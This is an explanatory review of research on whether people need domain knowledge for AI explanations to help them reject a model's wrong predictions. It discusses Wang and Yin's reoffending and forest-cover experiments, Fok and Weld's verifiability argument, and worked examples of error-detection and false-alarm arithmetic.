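# Do people need domain knowledge for AI explanations to help them catch wrong predictions?

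## What does it mean to check an AI's prediction by its explanation?

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to show people why a model made a particular prediction. Much of it serves decision support, where a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The explanation is supposed to help that person tell a sound recommendation from a mistaken one. Researchers often claim that it helps only people who know enough about the subject to judge the reasons. Here, an explanation is information that accompanies one prediction and either states what the prediction is based on or offers support for it. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject, such as housing or forests, not of AI.

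*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicts apartment prices, built from sales on the Upper West Side of New York. Its simpler version used two features (the pieces of information a model uses about each case), which were floor area and number of bathrooms. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the price, so in a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. A reader who doesn't know the right price can still see that someone living in a one-bedroom apartment has little use for a third bathroom, and suspect that the predicted price is too high. It is too high, because the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the experiment, however, participants who saw the model's workings corrected the price of this apartment less than those who did not.

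A second model predicts the main tree species on a plot of land. Its data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Covertype* (1998), which describes 581,012 plots of 30 by 30 metres in the Roosevelt National Forest in northern Colorado. Suppose the model answers "spruce or fir" and cites the plot's elevation and its distance to the nearest surface water. A lay reader can't tell whether those values are typical of spruce or fir. A forester who worked there would have some idea, because spruce and fir are the main species in Neota, probably the highest of the four wilderness areas in the data, while the lowest, Cache la Poudre, tends to have ponderosa pine, Douglas-fir, and cottonwood or willow. If the model cited a low elevation as a reason for predicting spruce, the forester would recheck the prediction.

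The apartment reader did not know the price. Someone who does know it can reject a bad prediction without reading the explanation, so the explanation can't be credited with the catch. The reader still needed knowledge from outside the screen, but some explanations do not require even that much. If a model identifies a mushroom in a photograph and marks a patch of grass as the decisive part of the picture, anyone can see that something has gone wrong. In these cases, the reader finds out something about whether the prediction is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) developed this idea into a general theory of when explanations help.

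### The usual experiment

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, followed what is now the standard procedure. Participants filled in a survey on how familiar they were with the task, went through a tutorial, and worked through 32 cases. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and gave a final prediction. One task was a yes-or-no version of the forest question, which asked whether the main species was spruce or fir. The other asked whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.

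In the label-only condition, people see the prediction without an explanation. This condition is necessary because a prediction alone already changes people's answers. An experiment that compares people who have an explained prediction with people who have no AI at all cannot separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's. Some researchers use a stricter baseline. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed their comparison group the model's confidence as well as its answer, reasoning that most models can easily supply a confidence score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) isolates the explanation in another way, by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision.

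*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so researchers could tell whether the advice changed it. Suppose a participant thinks a plot is spruce, the model also predicts spruce, and the plot is in fact pine. The participant will probably end up wrong, but the model may not have misled them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that when the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the outcome.

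However, people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation have already examined the case properly, which they might not do at work with the recommendation already on the screen. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for estimates before introducing the model, participants who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A two-step experiment may therefore overstate how many errors the same people would catch if they saw the recommendation from the start.

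### What the reader sees

Explanations come in several forms, and the forms differ in what they give a reader to object to.

| Type | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each feature matters to the model in general | Floor area matters most to this model, bathrooms second |
| Feature contribution | How far, and in which direction, each feature pushed this prediction | The third bathroom added $350,000 to this price |
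| Nearest neighbours | Similar cases with their known outcomes | Three similar flats and what they sold for |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would have altered the prediction | With $10,000 more income, the applicant would have got the loan |
| Image highlights | The parts of a picture that weighed most | A coloured patch over the cap of a mushroom |
| Written rationale | An argument in ordinary sentences | Two sentences on why answer C follows from the passage |

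Papers do not always use the terms "feature importance" and "feature contribution" in the same way. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, separates importance for the model as a whole from importance for a single prediction, and classes Wang and Yin's "feature importance" as the whole-model kind. To measure it, one shuffles a feature's values among the cases and sees how much the model's error grows. The more it grows, the more heavily the model depends on that feature. A result such as "elevation matters most" applies equally to the plots the model gets right and those it gets wrong, so by itself it can hardly point a reader to a particular mistake. A feature's contribution varies from plot to plot, so a forester who sees that a low elevation pushed a prediction towards spruce has something specific to disagree with.

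With example-based explanations, usually nearest neighbours, people judge whether cases are really alike instead of whether a reason is good, which can be easier. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an experiment on mushroom picking with 501 participants, nearest neighbours improved decisions more than image highlights did. The effects varied by mushroom, and explanations seemed to work best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a correct one.

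A written rationale may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used questions from the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam that tests logical reasoning, and found no automatic method that could write reasonable explanations for them. They took explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book, shortened them to at most two sentences, and wrote a supporting argument of the same tone and length for every wrong option. Language models now write such arguments easily. The study's design shows why the definition above includes information that merely "offers support", since a reader may see a fluent argument for a wrong answer and has to judge it on its merits.

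### Counting the right rejections and the wrong ones

On a yes-or-no task, a participant accepts or rejects the model's prediction. Error detection is the share of wrong predictions that people reject, and over-reliance is the share they accept. A group that rejects 40% of the wrong predictions therefore over-relies on the other 60%. A false alarm is the rejection of a correct prediction, which Raees and Papangelis call under-reliance.

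*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only people who had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched to it. The broader definition also counts people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong along with the model. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broader definition and ten the narrower, so their over-reliance rates are hard to compare.

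The most common measure of all, used in 16 of the 22, is the accuracy of the final decisions. It is a poor guide to whether people catch errors. Let *p* be the share of the model's predictions that are right, *D* the error-detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. On a yes-or-no task, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, the accuracy of the person with the model is

accuracy = *p* × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

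An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate overall while they catch fewer of the model's errors. In an invented example, a model is right on 80 cases out of 100, and people who see only its predictions accept 70% of them, without any ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. They accept 56 of the 80 right predictions and reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 62 correct decisions. If an explanation makes the model more persuasive and they accept 90%, still without that ability, they accept 72 right predictions and reject 2 wrong ones. They then make 74 correct decisions, a gain of 12 percentage points in accuracy.

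Something like this probably explains many of the early successes of explainable AI. Bansal and colleagues reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that in each one the model would have done better alone. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. The model helped people, but they would have done better still by accepting every prediction.

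Researchers are interested in complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. People can't achieve it by agreeing with the model every time. To give it a fair chance, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people were. When the task was to classify beer reviews as positive or negative, the model was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation of the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. On book reviews, the explanation instead raised accuracy on the model's mistakes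 by 5%. The researchers guess that those mistakes were easy to spot, and that spotting a few of them made participants warier of the model.

How often people follow the model is also a poor measure on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a model that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. If the person overrides only the wrong predictions, the final accuracy is 100%. If the person overrides only right predictions, it is 33.3%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following the AI too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The claim about domain knowledge concerns the second loss.

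### The claim as a test of four groups

The testable claim is that an explanation raises error detection more for people who can judge the features it cites than for people who cannot. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the size of the explanation's effect depends on the person's knowledge. Testing it takes at least four groups. The invented numbers below show the share of wrong predictions that each group rejects.

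| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Unfamiliar task | 30% | 25% | −5 points |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects, 15 − (−5) = 20 points. In the second column, people on the familiar task catch 40 points more of the errors, but half of that gap existed before anyone saw an explanation. People who know about housing reject more bad prices even without an explanation because they sometimes have a fair idea of the price.

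A positive difference can mean that explanations help only people with domain knowledge, or that they also help people without it, but less. Suppose the explanation had added 25 points on the familiar task and 5 on the unfamiliar one. The difference would still be 20, but people without knowledge would have gained too, so knowledge would strengthen the effect without being necessary for it. To show that explanations help only people with knowledge, an experiment has to find an effect close to zero or negative on the unfamiliar task, and it has to be large enough to detect a modest gain.

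The task must also leave room for explanations to improve people's performance. Experts who already catch 95% of the errors cannot gain 15 points. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review data of Bansal and colleagues together with an experiment on detecting deceptive text, and found that the tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could improve on people's performance without them. If explanations do not help on an unfamiliar task, readers may have been unable to judge the reasons given, or the reasons may have been of little use to anybody.

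The rows of the table can represent two tasks or two groups of people doing one task. Wang and Yin compared two tasks, predicting reoffending (more familiar) and predicting forest cover (less familiar), and concluded that the effectiveness of explanations differed largely between them. Such a comparison is easy to set up, but the tasks differ in more than familiarity. One may be harder, or its model may make stranger mistakes. Two groups doing one task see the same predictions and explanations, but people who know more about birds may also try harder on questions about birds.

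Error detection can also rise just because an explanation makes people suspicious. They then reject more correct predictions as well as more wrong ones, so we also have to check that false alarms don't rise to match. Suppose the model in the familiar task is right 80% of the time, and people catch 50% of its errors and reject 10% of its correct predictions. By the formula above, they make 82% of their decisions correctly. If the explanation raises error detection to 65% and false alarms to 12%, accuracy rises to 83.4%. If false alarms also rise by 15 points, to 25%, accuracy falls to 73%. Because this model makes four correct predictions for every wrong one, each extra point of false alarms cancels four points of error detection.

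## Why would checking an explanation require knowledge of the domain?

To reject a prediction because of its explanation, a reader has to check the reasons given. The rules of the task are enough to do this in some tasks, but others require facts about the subject.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify whether the AI's answer is correct. They limit this argument to single decisions made with AI advice, and accept that explanations may serve other purposes, such as debugging or auditing a model.

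Fok and Weld's ideal explanation resembles what computer scientists call a certificate. Take the question of whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link. If an AI answers "yes" and shows the colouring, a person can confirm the answer even if they could never have found the colouring themselves. A faulty colouring does not prove that the answer is "no", since a correct one may still exist. Fok and Weld see much the same structure in maze solving and in factual questions with answers from a trusted source, two tasks on which explanations have helped.

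Most explanations in decision support are not like this. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases about stunning special effects and an engaging theme. The review does contain those phrases, and they are positive, but further down the reviewer complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. A person can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, which makes the highlights unnecessary.

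The highlights may even be a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than whether the reader can check the answer, though many researchers treat it as essential. The complete list of weights in a large linear model is faithful, but no one could use it to verify a prediction. A justification made up after the fact is unfaithful but still good enough if it lets the reader confirm the answer.

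A person can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a solution. For the coloured network, they need one rule, which a child could learn in a minute. For the forest plots, the knowledge they need includes the elevations at which spruce grows. Task-specific knowledge is therefore broader than domain knowledge. How much a reader must know about the subject depends on how much work the explanation leaves them to do to verify the answer, and a list of influential features leaves them a lot.

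### How groups recognise a right answer

The condition has a precedent in the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's work on problem solving in groups, which Fok and Weld cite. Laughlin wanted to know when a group adopts a correct answer that only some of its members have found. His term for the property that makes this possible is demonstrability. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, list the conditions that Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986:

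1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for reaching the answer.
2. It has enough information to deduce the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the correct answer and is able and motivated to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise a correct answer when someone presents it.

Algebra problems come close to meeting all of these conditions, but jury verdicts do not. On algebra problems, one member with the right answer is usually enough to persuade the group, a pattern that Laughlin and Ellis called "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary, general knowledge and analogy, the group tends to adopt the right answer only if two members propose it. This is probably because people who do not know a word cannot tell whether a proposed definition is right, so they wait for a second opinion. A person who consults one AI model has only one adviser, which may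 not be enough for questions of this kind.

Fok and Weld say that predicting reoffending and deciding on loans, like reaching a jury verdict, may be tasks with no demonstrable answer. They also point out that people in a group can question each other, whereas most AI systems show a single fixed explanation. Levine and Smith note that whether an answer is demonstrable depends on people's abilities as well as on the task. An expert may be able to recognise a correct answer that a novice can't.

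Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, measured how well people recognise solutions they could not find themselves. Each of the 296 online participants worked on one of two kinds of puzzle. Some had to draw a closed loop that visited every point in a network exactly once. Others had to choose the winning move in a game where players take turns moving along a network until one gets stuck. Fewer than one in five solved the hard version of either puzzle. Participants then judged a correct solution, a wrong solution and their own.

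Among participants who had failed to find the loop, 88% accepted a correct one and 94% rejected a wrong one. In the game, only 36% of those who had failed to find the correct move accepted it when they saw it, and 45% rejected a wrong one. Both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could check a loop by tracing it with a finger, but a move wins only if it beats every possible reply, and few people can work through all of those. No AI took part, and domain knowledge in the ordinary sense played little role. People can know what a solution looks like and still fail to verify one because checking it takes too much work.

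### What a reader's knowledge does with a reason

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) ask what an explanation can do for someone who doesn't know the answer. They use "task-specific intuitions" to mean whatever that person already believes about the task, whether or not it is true. These intuitions range from solid knowledge, such as where the prostate is on a scan, to looser beliefs, such as that older people reoffend less.

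Chen and colleagues' main result is that, without intuitions about the task, people who have already seen a prediction cannot use an explanation derived from the model alone to tell whether the prediction is wrong. Given the case and the model, the explanation is statistically independent of the true answer. The proof also assumes that the prediction is the best the model can make, so the model's workings contain no clue to a better one. People without such intuitions can therefore do no better than follow the model every time, so they and the model together cannot outperform the model alone. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who must sort texts by topic without knowing any human language. The model predicts "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates that string of symbols with sports, but cannot tell whether it should.

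The result does not cover explanations that contain facts from outside the model, such as nearest neighbours shown with their real sale prices. As another example, Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular word, a figure that even someone without domain knowledge could use.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that an explanation also doesn't help an ideal reasoner who sees all the features of a case and knows exactly how features relate to outcomes, because the explanation only repackages the features and the prediction. Together, the two results imply that explanations of this kind can help only people who know something relevant but would not have applied it unprompted. For example, a reader can see that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms, but may not think about what the third one is worth until the explanation shows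 that the model added $350,000 for it.

Chen and colleagues describe two intuitions that an explanation can activate. One is about whether a feature is relevant to the answer at all. In Fok and Weld's example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung. A reader who knows where the lung ends can tell that the artefact doesn't support the diagnosis, even if they couldn't diagnose lung cancer themselves.

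The other intuition is about what Chen and colleagues call mechanism, which in simple cases is the direction in which a feature should push the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the explanation gives the defendant's long education as the main reason. Education is a sensible thing to consider, so the explanation passes the relevance check. But a reader who believes that educated people reoffend less will notice that education should have pushed the prediction the other way. The reader couldn't notice this if the explanation only ranked education as the most important feature, because a ranking doesn't show direction.

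A reader's intuitions can be wrong. In research on fake hotel reviews, models treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake, and it was a useful clue. Crowdworkers had invented the fake reviews for hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details more specific than the city, such as the street or neighbourhood. Yet most readers would call a city's name irrelevant to whether a review is honest, and Chen and colleagues first use it as an example of a reason that should arouse suspicion. A reader who rejected every prediction that relied on "Chicago" would have rejected some correct ones.

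Chen and colleagues also asked 242 American adults to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only an age and a level of education, and described either someone in their twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties who had only been to middle school. The researchers made up the model's predictions and explanations to control how well these fitted people's intuitions. The 106 participants who saw the two features labelled only as "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names.

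People who cannot interpret the features therefore tend to follow the model, as they should according to the theory. But the experiment measured whether people agreed with the model, not whether they detected its errors, and it had no label-only condition. Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly validate their theorems.

A second comparison in the same experiment isolates the effect of the reasons, using the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction matched these beliefs and the explanation was based on education, they agreed with the model 90.71% of the time. When the prediction was the same but the explanation was based on age, for example that someone would have a high income because they were 24, they still agreed 83.57% of the time. When the explanation was based on education but the prediction was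 the opposite of what they expected, agreement fell to 22.14%. Participants seem to have judged the answer far more than the reasons.

### When is it worth rejecting a prediction for its reasons?

Even a reader with good intuitions will sometimes reject correct predictions, and whether the rejections are worth it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Take a yes-or-no task on which the AI's error rate is *e*. The cited reasons look wrong to the reader in a share *h* of the AI's errors and a share *f* of its correct predictions. If the reader rejects a prediction whenever the reasons look wrong, and accepts it otherwise, accuracy changes by

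*e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

compared with accepting everything. The first term counts the errors caught and the second the correct predictions lost. The rule pays only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. Here are three invented cases.

| AI's error rate (*e*) | Reasons look wrong in errors (*h*) | Reasons look wrong in correct predictions (*f*) | Accuracy if the reader accepts everything | Accuracy if the reader rejects bad-looking reasons |
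|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 74% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 95% | 88% |

The reader in the middle row has no relevant knowledge, so the reasons look wrong equally often whether or not the prediction is. Objecting therefore lowers this reader's accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The reader in the top row finds fault five times as often with errors as with correct predictions, but this considerable skill raises accuracy by only two percentage points. The reader in the bottom row has the same skill but a better AI, and objecting lowers accuracy by seven points. At an error rate of 5%, *h*/*f* has to exceed 19 for objections to improve accuracy. A reader who catches half of the errors would have to object to fewer than 3% of the correct predictions.

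In Amir and colleagues' data, participants who had not solved the puzzle had an *h* of 0.94 and an *f* of 0.12 when they judged whether a proposed loop was correct. Their objections would give better results than accepting everything the adviser said if the adviser were wrong more than about 11% of the time. In the game, where *h* was 0.45 and *f* was 0.64, the adviser would have to be wrong more than about 59% of the time.

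People can score well on plain accuracy by accepting answers without checking them, so *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that gives wrong and right answers equal weight.

The rule is stricter than real life in some ways. A reader who dislikes the reasons can look at the case again before rejecting the prediction, as the forester would. Accepting a wrong prediction can also be worse than rejecting a right one, as it may be in screening for a serious disease. If it is ten times as bad, the ratio required at an error rate of 5% drops from 19 to 1.9, and the reader in the bottom row does more good than harm.

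On tasks with more than two possible answers, though, a person who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%, because Avery is better at finding the right answer after rejecting the AI's.

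### Why the reasons seldom give an error away

Fok and Weld name two obstacles to catching errors through explanations, and each affects one side of the ratio. One is that an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, like the model that highlighted real praise in a negative film review. Such errors reduce *h*. They are probably common, because a model trained on real data will mostly rely on features that matter, and its explanations will include those features even when its prediction is wrong. Domain knowledge helps little when the stated reason is sensible but is outweighed by something the explanation leaves out.

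An AI can also be right for a bad reason, or for one that looks bad, such as the word "Chicago". These cases raise *f*. They are the bigger problem when the AI is accurate, because there are then many correct predictions that the reader could mistakenly reject. A reader who distrusts the reason but doesn't reject the answer still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the AI saves them no time.

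Domain knowledge doesn't help readers catch errors that come from chance. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical features, for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the prediction is wrong for one of them. The explanation is the same for both, so even an expert can't tell from it which prediction is wrong. Readers therefore find fault with the explanations for chance errors about as often as with those for correct predictions. Suppose that half of the AI's errors in the top row of the table come from chance. The reader finds fault with 50% of the other errors but only 10% of the chance ones, so *h* falls to 30%. Accuracy then drops from 80% to 78% instead of rising to 82%, although the reader knows as much as before. Reoffending and loan repayment both depend heavily on events that nobody can foresee when the decision is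 made.

### Do intuitions about features suffice in practice?

Fok and Weld doubt that people's intuitions often help them find errors when an AI explains its predictions. Researchers offered explanations largely in the hope that intuitions would help in this way, but on most tasks explanations have not led to complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. People may become more confident when the AI's reasons match their intuitions, and they often find it easier to explain away a mismatch than to reject the prediction.

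Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from 25 papers, marking whether the explanation enabled verification and whether people and AI achieved complementary performance. Neither was true of 21 tasks, and both were true of five. On the remaining three, people and AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the prediction and a confidence score, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations. Feature importance was the explanation for 18 of the 29 tasks, and Fok and Weld do not count it as enabling verification on any of them. Written rationales enabled verification of answers to trivia questions, for example, but not of stock price predictions, which suggests that the task matters more than the form of the explanation.

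The two columns match suspiciously well. Fok and Weld do not say how they searched for studies, what rules they used to decide whether an explanation enabled verification, or whether anyone made that decision without knowing the results. If they already knew which explanations had worked, that knowledge may have influenced their choices and produced part of the match. The table also omits a think-aloud study of intuition by Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), which Fok and Weld cite in their text as a case where explanations revealed errors glaring enough to produce complementary performance. In two of the five successes, the rationales were interactive, which makes them hard to compare with a fixed list of features.

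For the question of domain knowledge, the more serious gap is that the table doesn't record what the participants knew. Complementary performance is also a much harder test than error detection. In the invented example, the reader in the bottom row catches half of the AI's errors but would still count as a failure, because the reader and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. A "no" in the table therefore doesn't show that the explanation failed to help knowledgeable people catch errors. *Explanations are a Means to an End* also cites a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. An average over so many tasks and readers could easily hide a benefit for readers with relevant knowledge.

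Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think results are mixed because researchers rarely state which intuitions an explanation is supposed to work with, and even more rarely measure whether participants have them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* supports them on one point by describing ways an explanation that doesn't directly reveal the answer can still help people who reason imperfectly. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and accept that an explanation can be useful just by making an answer easier to check.

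Both camps agree that a reader without relevant knowledge gets little from a list of features, and that a reader with such knowledge will sometimes catch an error. They disagree about how often that happens on ordinary tasks. Theory can't settle this, so researchers would need to give the same kind of explanation to people who can judge the features and people who can't, and count the errors each group catches.

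## What did the comparison of reoffending and forest cover find?

Wang and Yin compared types of AI explanation on two tasks in 2021. One was predicting reoffending, a subject on which most people have opinions, and the other was predicting forest cover in northern Colorado. One type of explanation met more of the researchers' goals than the others on the reoffending task, while many explanations met none on the forest task. The result fits the claim that people need domain knowledge to benefit from explanations, but it also fits several other accounts.

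### How the experiment worked

In Wang and Yin's pilot study, 83% of participants reported more prior knowledge of the reoffending task than of the forest task. In the main study, 782 people did the reoffending task and 561 did the forest task.

Most people have some idea how the facts used in models of reoffending, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier offences, relate to the risk of reoffending. The forest data are less familiar. They consist of measurements of terrain, including slope, distance to the nearest road and a shade index that runs from 0 to 255. Few people know whether 220 is a high value for shade at noon, let alone whether spruce tends to grow in places with that value.

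For each task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw only the model's predictions. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was feature importance, feature contributions, nearest neighbours or a counterfactual. The model's confidence was high for some of the 32 cases and low for others, so the researchers could test whether people followed confident predictions more readily. At the end, participants answered questions that tested their understanding of the model and rated how well they felt they understood it.

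Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so a difference between two groups on the same task is good evidence about the effect of the explanations. Comparing the two tasks gives weaker evidence about the effect of domain knowledge, because nobody can randomly assign people to know about crime or forests.

### What the explanations achieved

Wang and Yin drew three goals for AI explanations from earlier research. An explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and help them trust it when it is right but not when it is wrong. They call the third goal calibrated trust.

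In the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of these goals than the other types of explanation did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, although researchers often consider them closest to how people explain their own decisions. In the forest cover task, many explanations met none of the three goals.

The result for counterfactuals suggests that an explanation may not help even when the subject is familiar. One possible reason is that a counterfactual leaves out most of the grounds for a prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the explanation is that it would have predicted the opposite with two fewer earlier offences. The reader learns what would change the prediction, but not how much the defendant's age counted. A list of feature contributions shows how much age and earlier offences each counted, so it gives a knowledgeable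 reader more to disagree with.

Of the three goals, only calibrated trust directly concerns whether people reject wrong predictions. People can understand a model better and still miss its mistakes, as happened when they saw how the apartment price model worked. Recognising uncertainty is more closely related to catching errors, since a good model makes more errors when its confidence is low, but people don't always need knowledge of the subject to recognise it.

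An invented example shows why. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, each feature adds to or subtracts from a score, and the model converts the total into a probability. Suppose the score starts at zero, and on one plot elevation adds 2.0 in favour of spruce or fir, slope subtracts 0.5 and distance to water subtracts 1.3. The total is 0.2, which gives a probability of 55%. On another plot, the same three features add 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 2.8 and a probability of 94%. Someone who knows nothing about forests can tell that the first prediction is a close call, because the positive and negative amounts nearly cancel out.

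Whole-model feature importance can't show whether a particular prediction is uncertain, because it is the same for every plot of land. A counterfactual can, because it shows what change would reverse the prediction, and if that change is small, the prediction is uncertain. But the reader has to know whether, say, 50 metres of elevation is a small change. So how much domain knowledge people need depends on the type of explanation and on what they are trying to learn from it.

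Wang and Yin concluded that many explanations, though not necessarily all, met none of the goals on the unfamiliar forest cover task. This does not establish that explanations are useless to everyone without domain knowledge.

*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2022 journal version, covers three experiments and adds a second, more complex type of model. People can read contributions directly off a simple model like the one in the example, but software usually has to estimate them for a complex model. Feature contributions still met more of the goals on the more familiar subject when the model was complex, while many explanations again met none on the unfamiliar subject. This makes it less likely that the success of feature contributions depended on a simple model. But the journal version still compares only two subjects, so it does little to show that knowledge caused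 the difference between them.

### Trust can improve while people miss more errors

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) distinguishes undertrust, where people are too sceptical of the AI, from overtrust. On a yes-or-no task, undertrust means rejecting a correct prediction (a false alarm) and overtrust means accepting a wrong one (over-reliance). All other decisions show appropriate trust, so the share of appropriate decisions equals accuracy. That share can rise because people reject fewer correct predictions, more wrong ones, or both.

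Suppose a model is right on 24 of 32 cases and wrong on eight. The table compares a person who sees only the predictions with the same person helped by two different explanations. All the numbers are invented.

| | Correct predictions accepted (of 24) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 8) | Appropriate decisions (of 32) | Undertrust | Overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 16 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
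| Persuasive explanation | 20 | 3 | 23 | 4 | 5 |
| Revealing explanation | 16 | 7 | 23 | 8 | 1 |

Both explanations raise the number of appropriate decisions from 20 to 23. The persuasive explanation does so by making the person more willing to agree, and they miss one more error than before. Only the result for the revealing explanation supports the claim about domain knowledge.

Wang and Yin charted appropriate trust, undertrust and overtrust separately, but their main conclusions are about calibrated trust as a whole. To support the claim, feature contributions would have to reduce overtrust more on the reoffending task than on the forest task. A fall in undertrust could be useful, but it would not mean that people caught more wrong predictions.

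*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) re-examined the experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which explanations had seemed to improve both trust and decisions. The explanations had persuaded participants to accept more of the AI's predictions, whether or not they were correct. Participants' decisions still improved because the AI was much better at the task than they were. In the 2020 paper's own experiment, explanations of individual predictions did not improve trust calibration or accuracy, and accuracy tended to be slightly lower with them.

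### Why neither task counts as complementary performance

In their table of earlier experiments, Fok and Weld do not count reoffending or forest cover as a task where explanations led to complementary performance. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) also lists Wang and Yin's work among studies cited as evidence that people with AI help seldom do better than the AI alone.

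Fok and Weld's verdict is compatible with better calibrated trust on the reoffending task, because complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone, is harder to achieve than better error detection. In the invented table, the person with the revealing explanation catches seven of the eight errors instead of four, but still makes one fewer correct decision than someone who accepts every prediction. The verdict does count against the claim that explanations produce complementary performance on a familiar subject.

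### Does knowledge explain the difference?

The tasks differ in many ways besides how much people know about them, and some of these differences could produce the same result.

#### Perceived knowledge

Wang and Yin say people perceive themselves as having different levels of expertise in the two tasks. The 83% in the pilot study compared the two subjects, and someone can know more about crime than about Colorado's forests while knowing very little about either. People also rarely get the feedback they would need to get good at predicting reoffending. They hear about crimes in the news, and perhaps about the trial, but they seldom learn what the defendant did over the next two years, and they don't hear much about defendants who stayed out of trouble.

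Researchers can recruit people with relevant training instead. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) included both crowdworkers and people with a background in criminology or social work, some of whom worked in the criminal justice system and used a risk assessment tool in their jobs. Training doesn't guarantee skill at prediction either, but it is better evidence of domain knowledge than a feeling of familiarity.

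Still, to judge an explanation, people need some idea of how the features relate to the outcome, which they can have without being good at predicting reoffending. A person who knows only that young people with long criminal records reoffend more often could notice that a long record has lowered a model's estimate of the risk. The measure of perceived knowledge may therefore be good enough to distinguish the tasks, although it can't show how much useful knowledge the participants had.

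#### Opinions and stereotypes

Beliefs about defendants can also be prejudices. If an explanation cites a feature that a participant associates with criminals, the participant may accept the prediction more readily, even if the association is false or the prediction is wrong. Few people have prejudices about types of forest, so explanations could have a larger effect in the reoffending task because they agree with what people already think.

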